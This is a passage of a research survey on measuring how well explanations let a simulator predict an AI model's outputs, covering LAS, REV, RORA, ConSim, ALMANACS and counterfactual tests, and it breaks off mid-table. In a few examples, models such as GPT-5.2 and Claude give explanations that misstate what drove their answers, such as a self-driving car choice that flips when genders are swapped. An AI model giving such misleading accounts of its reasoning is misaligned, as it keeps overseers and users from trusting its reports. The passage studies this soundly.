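Prediction tests with people tend to be small because they take a lot of work. InterroLang's simulation task had six participants, and Hong and Roth's test had 28. In their 2020 study, Hase and colleagues judged 600 items by hand, which took 1,800 responses and covered less than 1% of their data. For the rest, they used a language model in place of people to predict the output from the input and the explanation.

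Language models are a very cheap substitute for human observers. *ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) ran a simulation test in 24,560 settings with GPT-4o-mini as the simulator, for about $7 in total. A model can also predict the same label from the text alone, from the rationale alone and from both, without one prediction affecting the next, whereas a person who has read the rationale can no longer judge the text as if they hadn't.

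### How closely models match people

In *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs*, Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues (2024) gave seven language models the tasks from an earlier user study of two kinds of explanation. The models reproduced most of the study's conclusions, although some matched people better than others.

Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, adapted five user studies for 14 models. They do not expect a model to get the same scores as people, only to rank the explanations in the same order. Let $\mu_H(i)$ be people's average score with explanation type $i$, and let $\varepsilon(i)$ be the amount by which the model's average differs from it. The model is certain to rank types $i$ and $j$ correctly if

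$$|\varepsilon(i) - \varepsilon(j)| < |\mu_H(i) - \mu_H(j)|$$

A model that scores 20 points higher than people with every type of explanation still ranks the types correctly, because its error is the same for each. Unequal errors are more likely to change the ranking when people's scores are close together. In one of the five studies, which taught people to make predictions about blood alcohol, accuracy was 63.6% with counterfactual explanations, 61.4% with causal ones and 59.0% with neither. A model may rank counterfactual and causal explanations in the wrong order if its errors for them differ by more than 2.2 points.

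In another study, healthcare workers used explanations to improve a classifier. The rankings of 12 of the 14 models correlated positively with the human ranking, but the 95% interval was entirely above zero for only five.

Hong and Roth used GPT-5-mini as the simulator when they compared different kinds of explanation. They call it an open question how closely scores from a model simulator match what people would do. In their earlier test, models and volunteers made the same prediction only about 60% of the time.

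### Leakage-adjusted simulatability

Simulatability gain corrects for labels that the simulator could have guessed from the input alone, but not for rationales that reveal the label. Hase and colleagues designed leakage-adjusted simulatability (LAS) to correct for both.

For item $i$, let $c_i(x, z)$ be 1 if the simulator predicts the classifier's label correctly from the text $x$ and the rationale $z$, and 0 if it does not. Let $c_i(x)$ and $c_i(z)$ be the same for predictions from the text alone and from the rationale alone. The effect of the rationale on one item is then

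$$g_i = c_i(x, z) - c_i(x)$$

This is 1 if the rationale corrects a wrong prediction, −1 if it makes a right one wrong, and 0 if it makes no difference. The simulatability gain is the average over all items.

To deal with leakage, the researchers sort the items into two groups. A rationale counts as leaking if $c_i(z) = 1$, meaning that the simulator can name the label without seeing the text. The test is rough, since a simulator that learns nothing from a rationale will sometimes guess right. With $n_0$ non-leaking and $n_1$ leaking items, the score is the plain average of the two groups' gains:

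$$\text{LAS}_0 = \frac{1}{n_0}\sum_{i:\,c_i(z)=0} g_i \qquad \text{LAS}_1 = \frac{1}{n_1}\sum_{i:\,c_i(z)=1} g_i \qquad \text{LAS} = \frac{\text{LAS}_0 + \text{LAS}_1}{2}$$

Suppose 90 out of every 100 rationales leak. On the leaking items, the simulator's accuracy rises from 75% without the rationale to 98% with it. On the other 10, it falls from 70% to 60%. The raw gain over all the items is

$$0.9 \times 23 + 0.1 \times (-10) = 19.7 \text{ points}$$

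while the adjusted score is

$$\text{LAS} = \frac{23 + (-10)}{2} = 6.5 \text{ points}$$

The rationales lowered accuracy when they did not give the label away. The raw gain hides this, but LAS shows it because it weights the small and large groups equally. This weighting also means that a few items can greatly affect LAS. If the test has only 100 items, the fall from 70% to 60% comes from one more wrong prediction, without which LAS would be 11.5.

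Grouping also does not fully remove the effect of leakage. In the leaking group, the simulator is tested first without a rationale and then with one that gives the answer away, so some of the 23 points may come from reading the label. LAS limits this group to half of the score.

Hase and colleagues do not regard leakage as a fault in itself. By their estimate, human-written explanations leak the label about 85% of the time in CoS-E and 97% of the time in e-SNLI. These high rates are unsurprising because a good reason for an answer usually points to that answer. "The text includes multiple instances of insults related to body shaming" reveals the label "offensive", but it also makes a specific claim about the tweet. LAS is meant to measure the value of such claims without penalizing explainers for making their conclusion obvious.

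### What LAS showed about four kinds of explainer

Hase and colleagues trained T5 models on SNLI and on the multiple-choice questions behind CoS-E. They built four systems, some of which write the explanation from the text alone and others from the text and a label. In each system, either one model learns both to label and to explain, or one model writes explanations and a second reads them before choosing a label. The two-model system that uses labels writes a separate explanation for every possible answer, and the second model picks the answer.

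The simulator was another T5 model, which the researchers trained to predict each system's outputs. During training, they randomly hid the text or the explanation so the simulator would learn to work with either one alone. In the table, accuracy is the percentage of predictions the simulator got right when it had both the text and the explanation, and LAS is in percentage points with a 95% interval. In the first row, the simulator predicts labels given by people.

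| Source of the explanations | SNLI accuracy | SNLI LAS | CoS-E accuracy | CoS-E LAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98.36 | 4.31 (±1.97) | 90.11 | 14.73 (±3.84) |
| One model, from text alone | 93.72 | −15.83 (±1.81) | 81.05 | −7.07 (±3.59) |
| One model, from text and label | 99.97 | 4.34 (±4.12) | 92.31 | −1.31 (±4.04) |
| Two models, from text alone | 93.87 | 0.55 (±0.87) | 82.21 | 3.76 (±1.83) |
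| Two models, from text and label | 99.84 | 6.74 (±4.53) | 88.53 | 10.32 (±3.39) |

Raw accuracy would have been a poor measure of these explanations. On CoS-E, the simulator was more accurate with explanations from the single model that used labels (92.31%) than with those written by people (90.11%), even though the model's explanations had an LAS score of −1.31, compared with 14.73 for the human ones.

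The best system came close to the human scores on both datasets. Hase and colleagues stress that its explanations match human ones only in how much their content helps this simulator. Systems that knew the label also did better than their counterparts that did not.

The exact scores depend on the training run and the simulator. When the researchers retrained everything from two other random starting points, the worst SNLI score was −5.55 in one run and −4.66 in the other, compared with −15.83 originally, although the order of the systems mostly stayed the same. The LAS of the human SNLI explanations fell from 4.31 to −1.09 when RoBERTa-Large replaced T5 as the simulator.

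Three of the researchers also played the simulator themselves, on 600 items. They agreed with the T5 simulator on whether an explanation leaked in 468 cases, or 78%. Most of the disagreements were leaks that T5 missed. Of the 214 explanations that it had put in the non-leaking group, the researchers could tell the label from 87. This matters because half of the LAS score comes from that group. (The researchers balanced their sample across the groups, so the proportions in the full data would differ.)

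Agreement on whether an explanation helped was weaker, with a rank correlation of 0.29. The explanation corrected the T5 simulator's prediction in 159 cases, but it corrected the human simulator's in only 50 of them. Often the person had already predicted the label from the text. LAS therefore partly measures which labels a small language model from 2019 could not predict without the explanation.

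The researchers then asked crowdworkers to rate explanations from 1 to 5 and collected 902 responses. The ratings had no clear relationship with LAS. Leakage was the best predictor, with higher ratings for explanations from which the simulator could predict the label. Crowdworkers may prefer clear explanations, but a study that relies on ratings could reward explainers for restating the answer.

Hase and colleagues also tried training explainers to help the simulator while penalizing leakage. In the single-model system that used labels, leakage on CoS-E fell from 85.58% to 75.21% and LAS rose from −1.31 to 3.08. The rise in LAS was not statistically significant, and only one of the four comparisons that used their more stable training method showed a significant change in LAS.

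### Other ways to score a rationale

Wiegreffe and colleagues used a simpler measure called rationale quality. It is also the simulator's accuracy with the rationale minus its accuracy without it, but it does not adjust for leakage, and the simulator has to predict the correct label instead of the model's. The researchers used the correct label because they added so much noise to some inputs that nobody could have simulated the model's output.

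On the first version of CoS-E, human-written rationales scored 21.26, while those from a model that generated the label and the rationale together scored −6.21. The negative score means that the model's rationales made the correct answer harder to find, but some may still have explained the model's predictions well. If a classifier makes a mistake and the rationale clearly supports it, the simulator is likely to choose the wrong answer too, which lowers the rationale quality score.

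*FRAME* (Chan, Nie and colleagues, 2022) has a premise that conflicts with the aim of LAS. It sets out to measure how consistent a rationale is with the predicted label. Nothing is more consistent with a label than the label itself, so a good metric should give its highest score to a "rationale" that consists only of the label. Existing metrics did not reliably meet the paper's requirements, because a pretrained simulator has already learned a lot about the task, and the effect of that learning is hard to separate from the rationale's contribution. A metric that used simulators without pretraining did 41.7% better on this requirement on average.

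The two premises suit different purposes. The bare label is a sensible maximum for checking that a rationale supports the label in the explainer's prompt, as Dolly's had to, but it should score close to zero if the aim is to find out whether a rationale gives the reader any other information.

Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2022), in *REV*, set out to measure that extra information. REV compares each rationale with a vacuous one, which only combines the question and the answer into a statement. For the question "Where can personal mushrooms be kept fresh?" and the answer "refrigerator", the vacuous rationale $b$ is "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator." One model estimates the probability of the answer from $b$, and a second estimates it from $b$ and the actual rationale $z$:

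$$\text{REV} = \log p_2(y \mid z, b) - \log p_1(y \mid b)$$

If the rationale raises the probability from 0.4 to 0.8, REV is $\log 2$, or about 0.69. A rationale that adds nothing scores 0, and one that points to a different answer scores below 0.

Chen and colleagues tested REV on ECQA, a better set of human explanations for the kind of questions used in CoS-E. The LAS and rationale quality metrics gave high scores to vacuous rationales, while REV gave them low ones. REV also ranked four sources of rationales in the same order as crowdworkers, whereas the other two metrics swapped the last two sources.

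However, REV works only if the vacuous rationale leaves some doubt about the answer. When there are only two possible answers, a statement that contains the answer may leave no doubt. Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this problem in *RORA* on StrategyQA, where every answer is true or false, and proposed a metric that ignores leaked labels.

RORA first trains a small model to predict the answer from the rationale alone, and uses Integrated Gradients to identify the words that model relies on. The researchers assume that such a weak model can only pick up giveaways, not reasoning. Next, another model rewrites those words to suit each possible answer, so some versions of the rationale hint at a wrong answer. Finally, the researchers train an evaluator on all the versions, always with the original answer as the target, so that it learns not to rely on the hints. The score is the log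 probability this evaluator gives the answer when it sees the rationale, minus the log probability given by a model that sees only the question.

One example question is whether Chuck Norris could ride a horse. The human-written rationale lists three facts: he is a person, horses are bigger than people, and people can ride horses. The table shows average scores for rationales like this one and for three altered versions. The metrics have different scales, so scores are comparable only within a column.

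| Rationale | RORA | REV | LAS | Rationale quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | 0.115 | −0.038 | 0.024 | 0.138 |
| Facts, then "The answer is True" | 0.119 | 0.145 | undefined | 0.406 |
| Question and answer as a statement | 0.043 | −0.005 | 0.131 | 0.376 |
| "The answer is True" | 0.038 | 0.147 | undefined | 0.406 |

RORA is the only metric here that gives the two rationales with facts similar scores and ranks both above the empty ones. LAS scores the restated question above the facts. LAS has no value in two rows because every rationale in those rows leaked, which left the non-leaking group empty and its average undefined.

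RORA scores for individual rationales correlated with human judgments at 0.36, compared with 0.05 for REV, which is a clear improvement but still modest. The judges were also told to ignore whether the rationale was true. Neither RORA nor REV checks facts, so a false statement that supports the answer can score well.

None of these metrics measures how a classifier reached its label. LAS uses the classifier's labels but nothing else about it, and rationale quality uses the correct labels instead. A rationale therefore gets the same score for any two classifiers that give the test texts the same labels, even if they work differently.

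### The ConSim protocol

In ConSim, the simulator predicts labels for texts other than the explained ones. Poché, Jacovi and colleagues designed it for concept-based explanations, which group a classifier's internal activity into themes and describe each theme with words. For a classifier that identifies people's professions from their biographies, the words for one theme might be "D.D.S.", "Dentistry" and "teeth".

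The test has three phases, similar to Hase and Bansal's forward test with students. The simulator first receives a description of the task, possibly with an explanation of the classifier as a whole. It then studies 20 texts with the classifier's predictions, possibly with an explanation of each prediction. Finally, it predicts the classifier's labels for 20 new texts without explanations for them, so no explanation can reveal a test item's label.

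As in Hase and Bansal's test, the classifier is wrong on half of the texts, so knowing the correct answers is not enough for a high score.

Three simulators ranked the explanation methods in similar orders. But when GPT-4o-mini could see the real class names, explanations made no detectable difference to its score. The researchers suspected that it was solving the task itself without using the explanations, so they also ran the test with class names such as "surgeon" replaced by labels such as "Class_0". Explanations then clearly improved the score. The researchers acknowledged that they had no proof that people would rank the methods the same way.

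### Rationales for another model's classifications

In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, published in September 2026, Poché and colleagues repeated the ConSim experiments and added feature attributions and free-text rationales. As in InterroLang's use of Dolly, a small language model wrote rationales for labels chosen by other networks. Unlike the Dolly study, this one included a baseline without explanations and a test on new texts.

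The researchers used one existing classifier for each of six datasets covering biographies, film reviews, news and emotions. For the biographies and one of the emotion datasets, they used groups of three classes that the classifier often confuses, such as dentist, physician and surgeon. The four simulators were Qwen-3.5-9B, Gemma-4-12B, Phi-4 and Llama-3.1-8B. Each made about 10,000 predictions for every type of prompt, compared with 54 guesses in the whole InterroLang simulation task.

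Qwen3.5-2B, which is slightly smaller than InterroLang's version of Dolly, wrote the rationales for the main comparison. The researchers had also tried Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Qwen's rationales led to higher scores than Llama's in 57% of comparisons, but the average difference was 0.17 percentage points and not statistically significant.

To measure the effect of the rationales, the researchers compared two prompts. Both contained the task description and the 20 texts with the classifier's predictions, but only one had a rationale for each prediction.

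| Simulator | Effect of adding rationales |
|---|---|
| Qwen-3.5-9B | slightly lower score, not significant |
| Gemma-4-12B | no significant difference |
| Phi-4 | slightly higher score, not significant |
| Llama-3.1-8B | significantly lower score |

Rationales did not significantly help any of the four simulators, although the paper's main text describes the gains from explanations as small but statistically significant. That description fits concept-based explanations, which usually added one to three points for the first three simulators, and attributions with Qwen. Poché and colleagues suggest that Llama's results could be due to its weakness as a simulator, since it agreed with the classifiers less than the others did. Rationales still give no significant gain when Llama is left out.

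This is roughly what one would expect, since external rationales depend only on the texts and labels, which the simulator had in both prompts. A rationale could still help by pointing out a pattern the simulator had missed, but an ideal simulator would not need it. Concept-based explanations, which come from the classifier's internal activity, produced the clearest gains. This fits the same reasoning, though such small differences support it only weakly.

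### How far class names go without explanations

As mentioned earlier, simulators scored above 70% on several datasets when they saw only a description of the task and the names of the classes. Even a simulator that agreed with the classifier wherever it was right had to match 40% of its mistakes to reach 70%:

$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times 1 + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.4 = 0.7$$

The shared mistakes likely arise in part because some texts mislead most models in the same way. A biography of an oral surgeon could easily lead both the simulator and the classifier to choose "dentist". Some of the datasets' labels may also be wrong, in which case the classifier's "mistake" is the sensible answer.

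On IMDB film reviews, by contrast, every simulator given only the class names agreed with the dataset's labels more than 90% of the time but with the classifier only about half the time. Adding explanations hardly changed this. The simulators were labeling the reviews themselves instead of predicting the classifier's output.

Across all the datasets, any two types of prompt led to the same prediction 77% to 90% of the time on average. Explanations that differed greatly in quality could lead to similar scores. To distinguish dentists, physicians and surgeons, one concept method gave "D.D.S.", "Dentistry" and "teeth" as evidence for dentist, while another gave academic words such as "Scholarship" and "Professor" as evidence against it. The average score was 71.2% with both methods.

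Poché and colleagues propose the shortcut hypothesis, which is that the simulators mostly solve the classification task from what they already know and explanations change their answers only a little. The gains from explanations were clearest for groups of similar emotions, such as anger, annoyance and neutral, where the correct answer is hard to guess. But they do not claim to have shown that the simulators ignored the explanations, some of which may have contained little useful information.

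The wording of the main prompt may have encouraged the shortcut. The researchers asked the simulator to assign a class to each text, without mentioning that the labels in the examples came from another classifier. In a second version, they told the simulator to reproduce the classifier's output even where its own answer would differ. This generally lowered the scores, so the instruction alone did not solve the problem, but they tested it only with concept-based explanations, not with rationales.

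### An empty explanation that wins when class names are hidden

Replacing "surgeon" with "Class_0" prevents the simulator from answering directly, but the simulator then has to work out which class each code stands for. An explanation can help with that without describing the classifier.

To demonstrate this, Poché and colleagues added a trivial explanation that only names the class the classifier chose. If the classifier chose "surgeon", the explanation is the concept "surgeon". When the real class names were visible, this made almost no difference compared with no explanation (0.2 points, not significant). When the names were hidden, it beat the best real concept method by 2.2 points and no explanation by 13.8 points.

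When the class names were hidden, the best real method beat no explanation by about 11.6 points (calculated by subtraction), several times its gain when they were visible. Much of the larger gain probably came from helping the simulator work out the class names. A list such as "Dentistry, teeth" reveals what "Class_0" means almost as well as the word "dentist" does.

The researchers did not test rationales with hidden class names, but the same problem would arise. A rationale such as "The text describes fitting crowns and dentures" identifies the class as clearly as its name would. Removing the class names from the explanations would not help much either, because synonyms and descriptions can still identify a class.

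The explanations in ConSim reveal the meaning of the codes, and the simulator can then classify the new texts by itself. LAS adjusts for a different kind of leakage, in which an explanation reveals the label of the item it accompanies. That cannot happen in ConSim, because its explanations never accompany the test items.

### Recommendations for tests with model simulators

Poché and colleagues recommend including a large share of the classifier's mistakes, since these show whether a simulator has learned about that classifier or just knows the right answers. They also recommend adding a trivial explanation that leaks the label to every comparison. If the trivial explanation scores highest, a high score is not evidence of a good explanation.

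Studies should use several simulators, preferably strong ones, and report the results for each. Someone who had used only Llama-3.1-8B would have concluded that rationales do harm, but the other three simulators showed no clear effect. Studies should also repeat the test often enough to get stable results. They should report effect sizes, because a one-point difference can be statistically significant but too small to matter.

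The last recommendation is to use new or difficult tasks that the simulator cannot already solve. The simulators in this study had at most 15 billion parameters and answered without step-by-step reasoning, and the researchers caution that larger models might behave differently. A stronger simulator might make better use of a rationale, but it would also classify film reviews better without one, so it would not necessarily make the test more informative on familiar tasks.

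## Predicting the model's answers to changed inputs

Changing the input makes a prediction test harder because the simulator can no longer get the label from the rationale alone and has to decide whether the stated reason still applies.

A simulator can succeed by repeating the model's first answer if the model usually gives the same answer to both inputs. A good test therefore includes many pairs where the answers differ. It also needs a baseline in which the simulator sees the first answer but no explanation.

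### Precision and generality

*Do Models Explain Themselves?* was the first study to test free-text explanations in this way. The researchers asked GPT-4 whether it is hard to get a BLT, a bacon sandwich, in Casablanca. GPT-4 said yes, explaining that Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people don't commonly eat pork. A reader would expect GPT-4 to say that pork belly is also hard to find there, but it said that it is not. The explanation was factually correct but gave the wrong idea of how GPT-4 would answer.

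For each explanation, language models wrote up to ten follow-up questions. Judges then decided whether the explanation implied an answer to each one. They had to follow the explanation even where it was false, so a claim that omnivores can use chopsticks implied that pigs can. The researchers dropped questions for which the explanation implied no answer. Let $C^*$ be the set of remaining questions, $h(x')$ the answer that the explanation implies for question $x'$, and $o(x')$ the model's actual answer. Precision is the share of these questions on which the two match:

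$$\text{precision} = \frac{1}{|C^*|}\sum_{x' \in C^*}\mathbf{1}[h(x') = o(x')]$$

An explanation's generality is 1 minus the average similarity between pairs of questions in $C^*$, the set of questions whose answers the explanation implies. "All birds can fly" scores higher than an explanation that mentions only eagles because it implies answers to more varied questions.

The researchers tested two models on StrategyQA and on a second task, choosing which of two replies to an online post people had preferred. People judged the StrategyQA questions, and GPT-4 judged the others. These are the precision scores in percent:

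| Task | GPT-3.5, chain of thought | GPT-3.5, post-hoc | GPT-4, chain of thought | GPT-4, post-hoc |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA | 77.3 | 76.8 | 81.1 | 83.9 |
| Preferred replies | 86.3 | 85.2 | 93.0 | 91.5 |

The researchers considered about 80% low for a choice between two answers. Whether the model explained before or after answering made no clear difference. Precision had almost no correlation with plausibility (0.012), although different people's plausibility ratings correlated at 0.388. Training models to write explanations that people like may therefore not make the explanations more useful for predicting the models' answers.

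The study had no baseline without explanations, so nobody knows how many of the correct predictions depended on them. A reader who knows the answer to a factual question can often guess what GPT-4 will say. When the researchers took questions that a model had answered correctly and forced it to defend the wrong answer, precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%. This shows that the test can detect bad explanations, but explanations may score high on precision simply because their facts are right.

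### Questions without a correct answer

Mills, Su and colleagues (2023) designed the *ALMANACS* benchmark to avoid this problem. They point out that a calculus lesson would help a simulator predict the answers of any model that is good at calculus, even though the lesson contains no information about the model. Their yes-or-no questions therefore have no objectively correct answer. The questions cover 12 topics, including moral dilemmas and hiring decisions, and come from templates with five blanks. The test questions fill some blanks with phrases the simulator has not seen in the examples.

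The simulator was GPT-4. It saw ten similar questions with the explained model's answers, either with or without explanations, and then estimated how likely the model was to answer yes to a new question. No explanation accompanied the new question, so none could leak its answer. If $y$ is the model's actual probability of answering yes and $\hat{y}$ is the simulator's estimate, the error on one question is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

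$$y \ln\frac{y}{\hat{y}} + (1-y)\ln\frac{1-y}{1-\hat{y}}$$

A perfect estimate has an error of 0. For a model with 3 billion parameters, the average error was 0.10 with or without the model's own rationales. For Vicuna, which has 7 billion parameters, it rose from 0.08 without rationales to 0.10 with them. Most of that increase came from one topic, situational awareness, where the error rose from 0.12 to 0.27. None of the other three explanation methods, which included Integrated Gradients, reliably reduced the error either.

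GPT-4 could use a good explanation when it had one. Mills and colleagues also had it predict the outputs of a simple artificial model whose workings they knew. A rough description of those workings cut its error from 0.54 to 0.30, and the exact weights cut it to 0.16. The rationales evidently lacked information of that kind. But both language models that wrote them were small even in 2023, so the result is weak evidence about explanations by current models.

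### A larger test with newer models

Mayne and colleagues studied explanations of answers from 18 models in the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. They took 1,000 pairs of questions from each of seven datasets. Six are tables of records, which the researchers turned into short descriptions. A model might use a description to predict whether a patient has heart disease or whether an employee will leave. In the seventh, Moral Machines, a self-driving car's brakes fail and the model chooses which group of people dies.

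For the six tables, the changed question describes another real record that differs from the first in at most two features. A language model can create impossible cases when it edits a record. An earlier method, applied to the breast cancer data, produced a patient in her thirties who had gone through menopause at 40 or later.

The 18 models' average accuracy on the six tables ranged from 39% to 67%, so a simulator could not do well just by knowing the correct answers, although simulators did so in some of the ConSim tests.

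Five language models served as simulators. Each saw the original question, the model's answer and the changed question, and predicted the second answer once without the explanation and once with it. The main measure, normalised simulatability gain (NSG), divides the improvement by the largest improvement possible:

$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{with}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1 - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}$$

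For Claude Opus 4.5, explanations raised the simulators' average accuracy from 74.00% to 81.38%:

$$\text{NSG} = \frac{0.8138 - 0.7400}{1 - 0.7400} = \frac{0.0738}{0.2600} \approx 0.284$$

In other words, the number of wrong predictions fell by 28%. For Qwen 3 4B, accuracy rose by slightly more, from 69.25% to 76.69%, but the NSG was only 24.2% because there were more errors to begin with.

| Explained model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | NSG |
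|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2% | 81.4% | 35.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.4% | 81.2% | 36.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% |

Explanations helped predict all 18 models' answers to changed inputs, with gains between 11.0% and 36.5%. Larger Qwen models wrote better explanations than smaller ones, but the proprietary models showed no clear trend with size.

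The gain also depended on the simulator. Explanations raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy from 65.0% to 76.9%, and Gemini 3 Flash's, tested on a smaller sample, from 79.4% to 84.2%. Gemini predicted better without explanations than Qwen did with them. Its normalised gain, calculated for this report, was also smaller, at about 23% against Qwen's 34%. People may benefit less than either model, since GPT-4's explanations raised accuracy by only two percentage points in the StrategyQA test with 28 volunteers.

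### Where the explanations failed

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five simulators predict the model's answer incorrectly after reading it. Among the ten models they list, the share of such explanations ranged from 5.8% for Gemini 3 Flash to 15.1% for Qwen 3 0.6B. The term is a little too strong, because the count includes cases that the simulators would have got wrong without the explanation.

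Some explanations are clearly misleading, however. In one Moral Machines scenario, GPT-5.2 let the car continue straight ahead and kill four men instead of swerving into four women. It explained that swerving would actively redirect the car at people. When the researchers swapped the genders, GPT-5.2 chose to swerve into the four men. Claude Opus 4.5 did the same.

In another case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a white woman who had never married earned more than $50,000. Its explanation relied mainly on her job as an executive and did not mention her race or marital status. Yet it predicted the opposite for a Black, divorced woman whose description was otherwise identical. Since race and marital status changed together, the example does not show which of them mattered. Across the income dataset, highly misleading explanations were no more common when race or sex changed than when they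 stayed the same, but they were more common when education or occupation changed.

Results also varied widely between datasets. The average NSG was 42.8% for diabetes but 6.0% for Moral Machines, where explanations from every Gemma model made predictions worse. Gemma 3 12B had an NSG of −30.4% on that dataset.

The researchers also tested two models on BBQ, a set of written questions about social bias. In one question, a truck driver asks for advice on raising funds while a professor makes mistakes in the paperwork, and the model must say who is incompetent. The gains were 9.4% for Qwen3-32B and 2.9% for Gemma 3 27B. BBQ is closer to ordinary text classification than a table of patients, so the larger gains on other datasets may not carry over to classifiers of tweets or reviews. But BBQ and Moral Machines both involve sensitive judgments about people, and the topic may matter more than the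 format.

Some errors were unavoidable because the models did not always answer the same question in the same way. The researchers estimated the highest possible NSG by assuming a simulator that always predicted a model's most common answer. This maximum was 77.8% for Qwen3-32B, which scored 35.6%, and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B, which scored 34.9%. Randomness therefore accounts for about a third of Qwen's shortfall from 100% and a seventh of Gemma's.

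### Explanations from another model

Explanations can improve predictions without revealing how the model reached its answer. The simulators often predicted that the model's answer would change when it did not. Among pairs where the explained model gave the same answer twice, the simulator gpt-oss-20b made this mistake in 35.4% of cases without explanations and 18.2% with them.

A text that defends the original answer may simply make a simulator more likely to expect that answer again. This would raise its accuracy when the answer stays the same and lower it when the answer changes. Overall, gpt-oss-20b gained 10.9 points. If the answer stayed the same in more than about 63% of the pairs, its accuracy must have fallen on the pairs where the answer changed.

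Mayne and colleagues tested whether another model's explanation of the same answer would help predict a model's answers as well as its own explanation did. They replaced each self-explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer to the original question. They compared the three best models in each family and left out simulators related to either the explained model or the explainer. The last column is a new calculation.

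| Explained family | NSG with its own explanations | NSG with another model's | Share of the gain that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 91% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 95% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 88% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 93% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 92% |

In all five families, a model's own explanations improved predictions of its answers more than other models' explanations did, and every difference was statistically significant. But other models' explanations still provided 88% to 95% of the improvement, or 84% to 97% when all 18 models were included. The lowest share in any comparison was 72%, when Claude Sonnet 4.5's explanations replaced those of GPT-5.2 with its reasoning turned off.

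This is encouraging for external rationales. The replacement explanations depended only on the question and the explained model's answer, which is the condition in the independence argument. They could still draw the simulator's attention to features that influence most models' answers, and that was apparently enough to produce most of the improvement.

The figures probably overstate how well an explainer in Dolly's position would do. Each replacement came from a model that had reached the same answer by itself and was explaining its own choice. Dolly's reasons for labels it would not have chosen would be less likely to match the classifier's.

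In one example from the employee data, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that a woman in an entry-level sales job would leave soon. GPT-5.2 put most weight on her short time at the company, while Claude emphasized that her salary and position were low for someone of her age and education. In the changed question, she has a postgraduate degree and has been there for three to five years. GPT-5.2 switched to predicting that she would stay, and Claude still predicted that she would leave. All five simulators predicted each model's new answer correctly when they read that model's own explanation, and incorrectly when they read the other model's.

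### Does the difference come from self-knowledge?

Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have privileged access to knowledge about themselves that no outside explainer can replicate. Most of the models write out their reasoning before answering and could have drawn on it in their explanations. The Gemma models do not write out their reasoning first, but their own explanations still did 1.7 points better than those from outside explainers, which the researchers take as evidence of introspection.

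The experiment does not establish that another model's explanations could never be as useful for predicting a model's answers as its own. Apart from the shared answer, the outside explainers had no information about the explained model's behavior, such as which features usually changed its predictions. The researchers also randomly varied whether a model wrote its answer or its explanation first. When the explanation came first, only the model's own explanation could have influenced its answer.

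Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, let the outside model learn. They collected examples of unexpected behavior in conversations and edited the prompts to find its cause. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misdescribed the output of a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts. After the researchers renamed two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the mistake in only 1 of 30.

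Karvonen and colleagues then trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B to predict whether such edits would change a model's behavior. They trained each model on examples of its own behavior and, separately, on examples of the other's. The outside model predicted as well as the model itself, so they found no evidence of privileged access. Their models were small and answered yes or no instead of writing explanations, so the result does not directly contradict the swap test. But it suggests that training on examples of a model's behavior can make up for at least some of what an outside model lacks.

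### Attributions, rationales and chains of thought

Hong and Roth compared explanations in a reading task, where a model answers a question about a passage or says the passage does not contain the answer. The changed input was a different question about the same passage. They used 1,204 pairs of questions and three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. GPT-5-mini predicted each model's answer to the second question.

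Some of the explanations were feature attributions put into words. A program altered parts of the passage to identify which sentences and words most affected the answer, then inserted the top result into a fixed template such as "The model mainly relies on the following sentences". In another version, GPT-4o-mini rewrote the attribution more fluently. The table shows how many percentage points each explanation added to the share of predictions that exactly matched the model's answer.

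| Explanation | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |
| Most influential sentence | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Most influential sentence and word | 8.9 | 8.1 | 8.8 |
| Post-hoc rationale | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Attribution rewritten by GPT-4o-mini | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Most influential word | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |

The rewritten attributions read better but helped much less than a plain quotation of the most influential sentence. Post-hoc rationales helped only slightly.

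These gains may come from new facts in the explanations rather than from the simulator learning how the model answers questions. The prompts printed in the paper contain the two questions, the first answer and the explanation, but not the passage, so an explanation that quotes the passage gives the simulator facts it did not have. Even a random sentence from the passage added 4.5 points for Llama, more than Llama's own post-hoc rationales did. The most influential sentence added far more than a random one, so the attribution contributed something beyond extra text.

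In one of the paper's examples, the new question is when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded. The chain of thought shown to the simulator states that the passage does not mention this office, and the simulator correctly predicted that the model would give no answer. Changing the question prevents an explanation from helping merely by repeating the old answer, but an explanation can still contain the new answer.

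The missing passage may explain only part of the advantage of chains of thought over post-hoc rationales. Post-hoc rationales could also draw on the passage, but they were about 30% shorter on average. The advantage also does not always hold. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* found no clear difference between the two, and in Mayne and colleagues' study, explanations that the Qwen models wrote for users were more useful than their raw reasoning, which was over five times as long.

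Chains of thought kept their advantage when a different simulator, DeepSeek-R1, predicted Llama's answers. They added 17.9 points, while the gain from the most influential sentence shrank from 16.9 points to 3.9.

Hong and Roth also gave the simulator one model's chain of thought and asked it to predict another model's answers:

| Model whose answers are predicted | Gain with its own reasoning | Average gain with the other two models' reasoning | Share of the gain that remains |
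|---|---|---|---|
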